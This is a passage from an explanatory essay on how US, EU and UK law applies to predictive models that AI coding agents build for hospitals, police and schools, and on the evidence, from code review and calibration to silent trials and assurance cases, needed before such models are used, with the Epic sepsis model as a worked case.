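*FDA Oversight of AI Software Developed by Health Care Providers* (Thompson and Snyder, 2023) treats software that physicians design for their own use as a separate question, and also looks at how the FDA treats other things that health care providers make or alter. Two of its comparisons suggest different answers. The FDA regulates hospitals as manufacturers when they reprocess single-use instruments, which suggests that it could do the same when they build software. But in March 2025 a federal court in Texas ruled that the FDA couldn't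 regulate tests that laboratories develop and perform themselves, because these are professional services and not devices. A hospital could argue that a model used only by its own staff is also part of a professional service. No court seems to have decided the question for predictive software.

#### Updates after approval

A company normally needs new FDA permission for a significant change to an approved device. Since 2022, the law has allowed it to submit a "predetermined change control plan", which describes the intended changes, their risks, and how the company will make and test them. If the FDA accepts the plan, the company can make those changes without applying again.

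Such a plan could suit a model that needs retraining each year on the same features. The company has to specify the changes beforehand, so the plan is a poor fit for an agent that may change the features, the data cleaning and the type of model in one night. A hospital that never sought approval for its model can't use such a plan.

Approval is also weak evidence that a model helps patients. The Medical Republic's *AI health tools not actually tested on health outcomes* reports that researchers examined 1,357 AI devices listed by the FDA and found only three that anyone had tested for an improvement in patients' health. Manufacturers had mostly needed to show that a device was substantially equivalent to an existing one.

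### Discrimination, policing and schools in the United States

Section 1557 of the US Affordable Care Act bans discrimination by health providers that receive federal money, and it applies whoever built the model. A 2024 regulation, with a deadline of 1 May 2025, requires these providers to make reasonable efforts to find out which of their decision-support tools use race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input. They must then make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination from those tools.

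The duty to search would not have covered the health-spending software, because it didn't use race as an input. The general ban on discrimination still applies to such software, but a patient would have to discover the problem and prove it. Federal enforcement against unintended discrimination has also weakened. An April 2025 executive order directed agencies to give low priority to cases based on a rule's unequal effects.

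No US federal law specifically governs predictive policing, but some cities have banned it. Santa Cruz, California, an early user of PredPol, did so in 2020, and Oakland followed in early 2021. Santa Cruz's ban is broader than the EU's because it covers predictions of where crime will occur as well as who will commit it. In most of the country, a police analyst can legally have an agent build a burglary forecast and use it the same day, subject to constitutional rights and general civil rights law.

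Federal law doesn't require anyone to validate a dropout model, though it protects the privacy of student records and bans discrimination in schools that receive federal money. California's new rules on automated decisions cover access to education, but they apply to businesses, which have until 1 January 2027 to comply, and not to public schools. Colorado passed a broader law on high-risk AI in 2024 that included education, but the legislature postponed it before it took effect, so a school there would need to check the current version.

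### The United Kingdom

The UK has no equivalent of the AI Act. Its medicines and devices regulator, the MHRA, usually treats software as a medical device if it applies an algorithm to help with clinical decisions. But many developers don't realise this, according to *Hidden risks of predictive models in healthcare* (Alderman, Riley and colleagues, 2025).

Future Medicine's *Predictive Health Models* (2025) summarises the analysis and quotes Alderman. Few predictive models have been rigorously tested in real conditions, and developers rarely re-evaluate them once doctors are using them, so nobody may notice if they get worse. Some use race or sex as a predictor with no biological reason. Alderman thinks stricter adherence to the device rules is part of the answer, but warns that high barriers could prevent people from developing better models. The analysis covers predictive models generally,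 but agents probably make the first problem more common, since a doctor who gets a model from a short request has even less reason than a professional developer to think she is making a medical device.

In Great Britain, the device rules mainly cover products that a maker places on the market. The MHRA has not treated a device that a hospital makes and uses only for its own patients as placed on the market, so the rules mostly don't apply to an in-house model. Northern Ireland follows the EU's rules. In England, the health service has separate clinical safety standards, DCB0129 for makers of health software and DCB0160 for its users. A hospital that builds its own software has to meet both, which includes keeping a record of hazards and having a qualified clinician oversee the process.

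Police forces can use crime prediction, and the government supports it. In August 2025 it announced plans for a map, due by 2030, that would show where crime is likely to happen. Forces must still comply with data protection law and the public sector equality duty, which requires public bodies to consider how their actions affect people of different races, sexes and other protected groups.

The equality duty may be the strongest existing rule against unreviewed code. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled against South Wales Police over its use of facial recognition, partly because the force had never checked, or had anyone independent check, whether the software was biased by race or sex. The manufacturer wanted to keep details secret, but that didn't excuse the force, because a public body can't delegate this duty. The ruling concerned software from an outside supplier. A force that has an agent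 write its software has even less of an excuse, because it can read every line. The same duty applies to state schools and NHS hospitals.

### A readmission model on one ward

A ward doctor exports two years of discharge records and asks a coding agent to predict who will return within 30 days. By the evening she has a model that uses age, sex, diagnosis, blood results and previous stays. Every Friday it ranks the patients who went home that week by predicted risk, and a nurse phones the top five. The doctor hasn't read the code or told the hospital's managers about the model.

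This probably isn't far-fetched. *Health care's emerging risk* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that 72% of 250 health security and AI officials surveyed for the security company Imprivata said staff were deploying AI tools or agents without formal approval from the IT department. Imprivata sells products that address this problem, and the figure covers all kinds of AI tools, not just predictive models.

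If the agent runs on another company's servers, EU and UK data protection law and the US privacy law HIPAA all require the hospital to have a contract with that company on how it will handle patient data. A personal account with an AI company is unlikely to come with such a contract, so a doctor who gives the agent patient data through one may break the law before the agent writes any code.

Whether the model is a medical device depends heavily on what the doctor intends it for, and the same script could serve both medical and administrative purposes. The purpose looks medical if the nurse responds to the scores by asking about symptoms and arranging treatment for patients who are getting worse, but administrative if the ward only uses the scores to plan how many beds it will need.

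US law separately exempts administrative software, which includes software for "population health management" and for predicting future use of services from past insurance claims. The hospital could argue that the Friday calls are population health management. It could also compare the model to the lung transplant software, since a nurse who phones days after discharge isn't making a decision in minutes. The FDA could reply that it already regulates software that predicts hospital admission for heart failure, and that the doctor can't explain the basis for the scores. Both positions are reasonable, and nobody is likely to test them unless a patient is harmed.

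In the EU, the hospital would have a clearer problem if the model is a medical device. The hospital would be the manufacturer, and it couldn't use the in-house exemption because it would have no quality system for the model, no documentation, no published declaration and no explanation of why existing readmission tools weren't good enough. Managers could fix much of this if they knew about the model, but probably not quickly.

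| Question | European Union | United States | Great Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is responsible? | The hospital | The hospital for privacy and discrimination; disputed whether anyone is a device manufacturer | The hospital |
| Is it a medical device? | Probably, if the calls are meant to prevent illness | Disputed | Probably, but most device rules don't reach in-house use |
| Must an outsider approve it first? | No, if the hospital meets the in-house conditions | Only if the FDA treats it as a device and enforces the rules | No |
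| Must anyone check for bias? | Not under the AI Act unless the model is high-risk, and then from December 2027 at the earliest | Yes, because age and sex are inputs | Yes, in an NHS hospital |
| Must a competent person read the code? | Not explicitly, but a device needs verification and validation | No | Not explicitly, but England's standards require a safety assessment |

Other legal limits apply if the doctor shares the model with a colleague at another hospital. In the EU, the hospital can't transfer an in-house device to another legal entity. In Great Britain, supplying it could count as placing it on the market. In the US, the doctor could no longer say that the model was only for her own practice. Instead of the model, she could send her colleague the request she typed, and the second hospital's agent would build a new model from that hospital's records. Device law has no obvious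 rule for this, although sharing the request may spread the same mistakes as sharing the code.

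## Evidence needed before a model is used on people

A hospital can often use a model built by an AI agent without outside approval, so it has to decide how much evidence to require. Hospitals face the same decision when they buy models from established companies, and they have often decided badly. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted a commercial model for predicting sepsis, and when researchers tested it at one of them, it missed two thirds of the cases.

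### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells software for patient records, released a model that scored each hospital patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83.

Researchers at the University of Michigan tested a sepsis prediction model on their own hospital's records in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021). The records covered 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 adults between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays, and the model's AUC was 0.63.

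At the alert level examined, the model flagged 6,971 hospital stays, or 18% of the total. It caught 843 sepsis cases, about 12% of the flagged stays, and missed 1,709. Only 183 of the patients it caught hadn't received antibiotics in time. The hospital would therefore have had to respond to 38 flagged patients for each one whose treatment the model might have improved.

Much of the gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures came from how Epic labelled sepsis cases. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic used billing records to identify patients with sepsis and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model also used antibiotics as a feature, so it could score well by detecting that a doctor already suspected sepsis, which doesn't help the doctor. In a follow-up described in the University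 of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024), researchers used only data from before patients had received treatments or tests, and the model did no better than chance.

Epic objected that the 2021 study hadn't allowed for the tuning that hospitals are supposed to do before they switch the model on, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Results varied between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites outside tests of the original model with AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. This variation is a reason for each hospital to test the model before relying on it, but Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) say in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* that hospitals commonly adopt such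 tools without doing so.

In 2022 Epic released a second version, which each hospital can adjust using data from its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score at which the model catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
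| Share of flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out because the model had no reliable score in time | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

The new version did better than the old one at every site. The study wasn't designed to find out whether the new version saved lives. As of August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, and more than 100 organisations were still using the old one.

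People built both versions, so a hospital can't avoid these problems by refusing models built by agents. It needs to require the same evidence whether a person or an agent wrote the code.

### The stages and who signs them

*Reporting guideline for the early stage clinical evaluation of decision support systems* (Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues, 2022) compares the testing of medical AI with the phases of a drug trial. Developers test a system on old records, run it without letting its output affect care, try it on a small scale with real patients, compare it with usual care in a large trial, and then continue to monitor it. The table adds the steps that come before any test. Its signatories are suggestions, based on who could find each kind of fault in the experiments with expert reviewers.

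| Stage | What it must show | Who signs |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose and label | What decision the model will inform, and what the recorded outcome means | The head of the service and staff who know the records |
| Code review | The code does what the purpose document says | A statistician or data scientist who didn't request the model |
| Test on untouched data | The model beats the present method | The person who held the data back |
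| Calibration | A predicted 20% happens about 20% of the time | A statistician |
| Subgroup tests | No group gets much worse predictions, as far as the numbers can show | A statistician and whoever is responsible for equal treatment |
| External validation | The model works in another place or period | An analyst from that place, or one who didn't build the model |
| Silent trial | The model works on live data, and staff could handle the workload | The manager of the staff who will use it |
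| Study of decisions | People do better when staff have the model | An independent researcher and an ethics board |
| Monitoring and withdrawal | Someone will notice a failure and can switch the model off | A named senior manager |

#### Before any score

The purpose document can be a single page, but someone has to write it before the agent starts, because anyone who writes it afterwards will be tempted to describe whatever the agent built. For the readmission model, it might say that a nurse will phone the highest-risk patients within three days of discharge, that the model may use only what the hospital knew when the patient left, and that the label is any unplanned return within 30 days. It should also list known gaps, such as returns to other hospitals. A doctor who treats sepsis might well have objected to a document that dated the illness from the first order for antibiotics.

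The code reviewer then compares the program with that page, going line by line through the code that selects patients and builds features. Running software checks first can save the reviewer some time.

#### A test that matches the use

Whoever held back the untouched data runs the finished model on it once and compares the result with that of a simpler method. For example, a nurse could already rank patients by how many times they were in hospital last year. If the model hardly improves on that ranking, there is little reason to accept its risks.

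The test also has to count successes as staff will experience them. At Michigan, the second Epic model caught 60% of sepsis cases if any score before the onset counted, even one from days earlier. When Wong and colleagues judged each score by whether sepsis followed within four hours, the model caught only 25% at the same cut-off, and 2% of its high scores were right. The first method suits a hospital that puts patients on a watch list, while the second is closer to what a nurse would experience if she had to respond to every alert.

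#### Calibration

To check calibration, the hospital groups patients by predicted risk and counts how many in each group return. If 500 patients each had a predicted risk of 20%, about 100 should return. Chance could easily produce a count from 82 to 118, but 150 would mean the model understates the risk.

Agents can spoil calibration with the oversampling described earlier. Suppose 15% of patients return, and an agent copies their records until they make up half of the training data. This multiplies the odds of returning by 0.85/0.15, or about 5.7. A patient with a true risk of 20% has odds of 0.25, which become 1.42, so the model predicts a risk of 59%. The ranking of patients, and so the AUC, needn't change. A hospital that phones only the top 100 patients might never notice the error, but one that phones everybody above 50% would find its list far too long.

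#### How many patients a subgroup test needs

The sensitivity of a model is the share of real cases that it flags. If a group has n real cases and the measured sensitivity is s, the 95% interval is roughly

s ± 1.96 × √(s(1 − s)/n).

With s = 0.85 and 40 cases, the square root is 0.056 and the margin is 0.11, so the true sensitivity could be anywhere from about 0.74 to 0.96. To reduce the margin to 0.05, the hospital needs 1.96² × 0.85 × 0.15/0.05² ≈ 196 cases. Only patients who return count towards the 196, so the full sample must be much larger.

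| Real cases in the group | 95% interval | Patients needed if 15% return |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.74 to 0.96 | 267 |
| 100 | 0.78 to 0.92 | 667 |
| 196 | 0.80 to 0.90 | 1,307 |
| 1,000 | 0.83 to 0.87 | 6,667 |

The formula is slightly inaccurate for small groups. The Wilson interval is better and runs from 0.71 to 0.93 for 40 cases, so the model could be missing more than a quarter of that group's returning patients.

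Comparing two groups takes still more data, because both measurements are uncertain. With 196 cases in each group, the margin of error on the difference is 0.07. An instruction to keep the difference within three percentage points is therefore hard to check. Even measuring the difference to within three points would take about 1,090 returning patients in each group, which means more than 7,000 patients per group in the test data.

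Even a very large study can include too few cases to show how well a model works for a small group. Among the 227,091 visits in the Epic study, only 198 Asian patients had sepsis, 30 of them at MetroHealth. If the model caught 60% of those 30, the 95% confidence interval for that rate would run from about 42% to 78%. Wong and colleagues compared AUCs by age, sex, race and ethnicity and found no major differences beyond those they would expect from each group's rate of sepsis. That is reassuring for the larger groups but provides little evidence about the smallest ones at a single site.

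A hospital with too few cases can pool results with other hospitals or keep collecting cases after launch. Either way, it should publish the confidence interval, because a finding of no difference means little if the test could have missed a difference of 20 percentage points.

#### Another place, then live data

If a hospital will use the model only on its own patients, the most relevant external validation uses its patients from a later period, because the model will score future patients. A model that will be used elsewhere needs a test in each new place. *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) repeats a saying among statisticians that "there is no such thing as a validated prediction model." In the Epic table, Michigan needed a cut-off of 14 to catch 60% of cases, and would have caught fewer with Emory's cut-off of 37.

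In a silent trial, the model scores current patients, but the staff treating them don't see the scores. Running the model live exposes cases where old records made data look available sooner than it was. For instance, the second Epic model isn't reliable in the first hour unless a blood count has come back, and hospitals differ in how fast they can get one. The trial also shows staff how many alerts they would face each day.

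In a silent trial, nobody acts on the scores, so they can't change the outcomes. Wong and colleagues couldn't rule out such an effect in their study because the model was already live, and its alerts might have prompted doctors to order the cultures and antibiotics that the researchers used to define sepsis. They found that the rate of sepsis hadn't changed, which makes a large effect less likely. A silent trial is easiest before anyone relies on a model. Wong and colleagues would have preferred to test both versions silently, but the hospitals already depended on the alerts.

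Collecting enough cases need not take long. A hospital that discharges 1,000 patients a month, 150 of whom return within 30 days, would have 196 returns from about six weeks of discharges, plus 30 days to wait for the last outcomes. For a group that makes up a tenth of its patients, though, reaching the same number would take 13 months.

#### Whether decisions improve

A model can pass all of these tests and still make no difference, because staff ignore it or the help doesn't work. Two trials can separate these causes. In one, the hospital randomly chooses which patients on the model's list get a call, to learn whether the calls prevent returns. In the other, it randomly assigns some wards to use the model's list and others to use the nurses' own judgement, to learn whether the model picks patients better than the nurses do.

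An ordinary hospital could run the first trial. Suppose 50% of the patients on the list would return without a call and 40% with one. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference, the hospital would need about 385 patients in each group, which would take eight months if each monthly list had 100 names. The second trial would need more patients because both groups get calls, so the difference between them is likely to be smaller.

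#### Monitoring and withdrawal

More than 100 organisations were still using Epic's original model four years after the Michigan study and nearly three years after its replacement came out. Some may have had good local results. But a model stays in use by default if nobody is responsible for deciding whether to switch it off.

The hospital should write the rule for withdrawing the model before launch and name the person who will apply it. A fall in AUC is a poor trigger by itself, because AUC can fall when the nurses' calls prevent the outcomes the model predicted. Other warning signs don't depend on outcomes: a feature that is suddenly missing for a tenth of patients, a call list twice its usual length, or a new record system. If more patients qualify for a call than the nurses can phone, choosing among them at random would let the hospital keep comparing patients who were called with those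 who weren't, at no extra cost.

### Three checklists from medicine

Medical researchers have written standards that cover much of this evidence. Collins and colleagues present TRIPOD+AI, a list of 27 items that a paper about a prediction model should report. The items include the model's intended purpose and users, the expertise users need, the reason for choosing the outcome, how the developers handled missing data, where to find the code, and performance with confidence intervals for important subgroups. Several of these items would reveal choices that an AI agent made without anyone seeing them. The checklist covers only reporting, so a paper can satisfy every item even if its model is bad.

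*PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) provides 16 questions for judging how well a model was developed and 18 for judging how well it was tested. The two sets are separate because a biased test can make a badly built model look good, when a sound test could reveal its faults. One question is whether the features would be available when the model is meant to be used. Checking this would have caught the diagnosis codes in predictions of death. Other questions are whether there is evidence that the developers avoided leakage, and whether they recalibrated the model after correcting for a rare outcome. Failure to recalibrate is what turned 20% into 59%.

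The third standard, DECIDE-AI, by Vasey and colleagues, covers the first small studies in which a system affects real patients. It has 17 items specific to AI and 10 general ones. Researchers should report the exact version of the system, every change to it during the study and when it was made, errors and harms, how often users disagreed with the system, and how users' performance changed with practice.

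An agent could fill in all three forms in a few minutes, but a person has to check the answers against the code and data because the code may depart from the plan, as it did in the eye study. A manager with no statistical training can still use the forms by giving the 34 questions to a reviewer and asking for evidence beside each answer.

All three standards are for health care. Many of the PROBAST+AI questions would need little rewording to suit a model that predicts dropout or burglary, but police forces and schools would have to choose to use them.

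### What an assurance case adds

A hospital could complete every stage and still have reports that don't add up to a reason for using the model. An assurance case, or safety case, supplies that reason. *Artificial intelligence in health care*, an article on accountability and safety, describes it as a document in which developers use evidence to argue that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. Writing the argument down exposes assumptions people hadn't noticed they were making.

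For the readmission model, part of it might look like this:

| Claim | Evidence | Assumption that could fail |
|---|---|---|
| The list contains patients likely to return | Test on untouched data, and silent trial | Few patients return to other hospitals |
| Patients who aren't on the list lose nothing | Usual follow-up continues for everyone | Managers won't cut usual follow-up to save money |
| The model misses similar shares of Black and White patients | Subgroup test with intervals | Both groups' returns are recorded equally well |
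| Staff will notice if the model breaks | Weekly check and a named person | Someone covers for that person's holidays |

No accuracy test would reveal the second assumption, but the hospital could do more harm by cutting ordinary follow-up than by using a slightly worse model.

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) provides a method for arguing that a system with a machine-learning part is safe. It starts from the dangers of the whole system and traces each to a requirement for the machine-learning part, and then to evidence that the part meets it. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies the full method to a car's emergency braking system for pedestrians. The method produces 34 pieces of evidence, which would be excessive for a low-risk model, such as one that produces a list of phone calls.

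Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, applied the method to the AI Clinician, a research model that recommends doses of fluids and blood-pressure drugs for sepsis:

1. They defined four dangerous decisions, such as giving little or no treatment to a patient whose blood pressure is very low.
2. They counted these decisions in 984,269 data points from intensive care records. Doctors had made 21,489 of them, and the model would have made 20,079.
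3. They trained the model again with a penalty for each dangerous decision, and the count fell to 18,929.

The retrained model would still have made 88% as many dangerous decisions as the doctors, but the developers now knew which ones and how often, which an overall score would not have shown. The comparison with doctors is uncertain because a doctor may have had a good reason for a seemingly dangerous decision that the records don't show, and because there is no agreed threshold for dangerously low blood pressure. Festor and colleagues call their approach necessary but not sufficient.

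An assurance case can also be too narrow. *Safety design guidelines for clinician–AI interaction in computer-aided diagnosis systems* points out that arguments about the AI component alone don't fully address how clinicians use it. A well-written argument can persuade people of something false, so whoever approves the case should ask someone else to look for flaws in it.

### What changes when an agent is the builder

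An agent given the same request twice will probably produce two different models. The melanoma models that Richter and colleagues got from repeated requests varied widely, so a reviewer who tests one of them learns little about the rest. A hospital's approval of a readmission model must therefore cover one particular file, not every model that its agent makes for the same request.

DECIDE-AI defines a version as a unique reference for the state of all the system's components at one point in time. For a model built by an agent, those components include the fitted model, the code that prepares the data, the versions of the software libraries, the query that extracts the table from the hospital's records, and the cut-off. The hospital can store a digital fingerprint of the files and have the computer check the files against it before each run. If the model uses a language model to read doctors'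 notes, as the one for children's head injuries did, the hospital has to keep that language model at a fixed version too. Otherwise, an update from its supplier could change every patient's score.

The hospital also has to keep the logs of rejected attempts, including whole runs that it discarded, because a reviewer who gets only the winning model and its score can't tell how many others were tried. Suppose the bar is an AUC of 0.80 on the untouched data, the standard error is 0.02, and the agent always produces models with a true AUC of 0.77. Each model has about a 7% chance of passing by luck. If a manager repeats the request ten times and each result gets its own independent test, the chance that at least one passes is 50%. If all ten were tested on the same patients, the errors in their scores would be related and the chance would be lower, but still well above 7%.

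A frozen model goes out of date as the hospital changes. The hospital can let an agent build a replacement each year and run it silently alongside the approved one. If only the training data are new, repeating the tests and the silent trial may be enough. If the label or the set of features changes, the reviewers also need to recheck the purpose document and the code, because they agreed to the old version.

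A frozen model can also become unsafe when the way it is used changes. *Recoverability-Centered Trajectory Governance for Long-Horizon Clinical AI Agents* makes this point about agents that take part in treating patients, and ties the safety case to the combination of model, task and workflow in use. If a hospital halves the number of nurses making calls, the evidence for the old arrangement no longer covers the new one, even though the code is identical.

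### Policing: whether to predict at all

A police force has to decide whether to make such predictions at all before the first stage, defining the model's purpose. It can't decide this from the later tests, because any distortion from patrols in the training data would also be in the untouched data, and validating the model in another city would only add that city's distortion.

The decision also shouldn't be left to the analyst who has the agent, or to the force alone. In Santa Cruz and Oakland, the city governments decided. Whoever decides needs to know what officers would do differently in a place the model picks, whether victims report most of the crimes in question, and whether anyone can measure the results without using the force's own patrol records. If nobody can, the force can't get the evidence that the later stages require and should stop there.

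A police force could first test a burglary forecast without changing its patrols, comparing the forecasts only with burglaries that residents reported. It could then use the forecasts in randomly chosen weeks and measure whether burglaries fell, ideally with a survey of victims as well. Arrests would be a bad measure because they depend on where officers go.

A score for individuals is much harder to justify, because the outcome it is trained to predict is usually an arrest or conviction, and no survey can show which offences each person committed without being arrested or convicted.

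### Schools: whether the help works

A school should test whether the help it plans to offer works before it tests a model for choosing who gets it. In Wisconsin, the scores ranked students fairly well, but it remained uncertain whether they helped anyone graduate. A district that plans to offer tutoring could pick students by a simple rule, such as missing more than a tenth of school days, and offer it to a random half of them. If the tutoring doesn't work, picking students more accurately won't fix it. If it does, the district can then compare the simple rule, the teachers' own choices and an agent's model as ways of choosing students.

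An eighth-grader's graduation is more than four years away, so a silent trial that waited for the real label would finish after the approved version of the model was out of date. The district could use an earlier outcome, such as courses passed in ninth grade, but that is another proxy, and people who know the students should agree that it is reasonable. The counsellors who will provide the help should sign the purpose document along with the data office, because they know what help they can offer and to how many students.

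### Are these demands too high?

Delaying the use of a better model can lead to deaths. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, each hour's delay in treating sepsis is associated with a 4% increase in mortality. A hospital that insisted on a full trial before replacing Epic's first model with the second would have kept using the worse one during the trial. A new model should be compared with current practice, which is sometimes a bad model or an overworked nurse's guess.

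A hospital that applied all nine stages to agents' models and none to its other software could also fairly be accused of a double standard, because it would be penalising models for how they were built rather than for the risk they pose. *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* (Hekler and Buettner, 2026) reports that of 521 AI devices the FDA had authorised, only 22 had been through a randomised trial. Moons and colleagues cite two decades of reviews in which most published health prediction models were of poor quality.

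The poor record of human-built models is a reason to test them as well as agent-built ones. Using an agent mainly changes how many models get built. When a model took a data scientist months to build, that work limited how many a hospital could have, and at least one person understood each of them. Agents remove both safeguards, but they also make some of the testing faster, because they can calculate calibration and subgroup results in minutes. Experts' time is still limited and outcomes still take time to observe, so it makes sense to reserve expert review and outcome tracking for the models that can do the most harm.

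The evidence required before a model is used could depend on what happens to a person when the model is wrong and whether anyone would discover the error.

| Use | If the model is wrong | Evidence before use |
|---|---|---|
| Planning next week's beds | Staff correct it within days | Purpose, code review and a test on a later period |
| Choosing who gets an extra phone call | Some people miss an extra service | The same, plus calibration, subgroup tests and a short silent trial |
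| Raising a sepsis alarm, or moving a student to an easier course | Late treatment, wasted staff time or lost opportunities | Every stage, with the study of decisions starting on a few wards or in a few schools |
| Withholding treatment, or deciding on detention | Severe harm that may never appear in the records | Every stage, including a randomised trial where that is ethical; otherwise no use |

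All four need monitoring and a person who can switch the model off. For bed planning, that could be the person who already compares the forecast with the number of occupied beds.

The level of evidence must depend on how the model is used. A bed-planning model may calculate each patient's risk as an intermediate step, and someone will eventually want to use those figures to help decide who can go home early. The code would be the same, but that use would fall in the third or fourth row of the table instead of the first, and the hospital would need the evidence for that row before starting.

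Nobody seems to have tested whether a scheme like this works better than a single standard for everything. People who want to avoid a review could describe an alarm as a planning tool. A hospital can make that harder by having someone other than the requester choose the level, and by keeping a public list of its models and the use it has approved for each.
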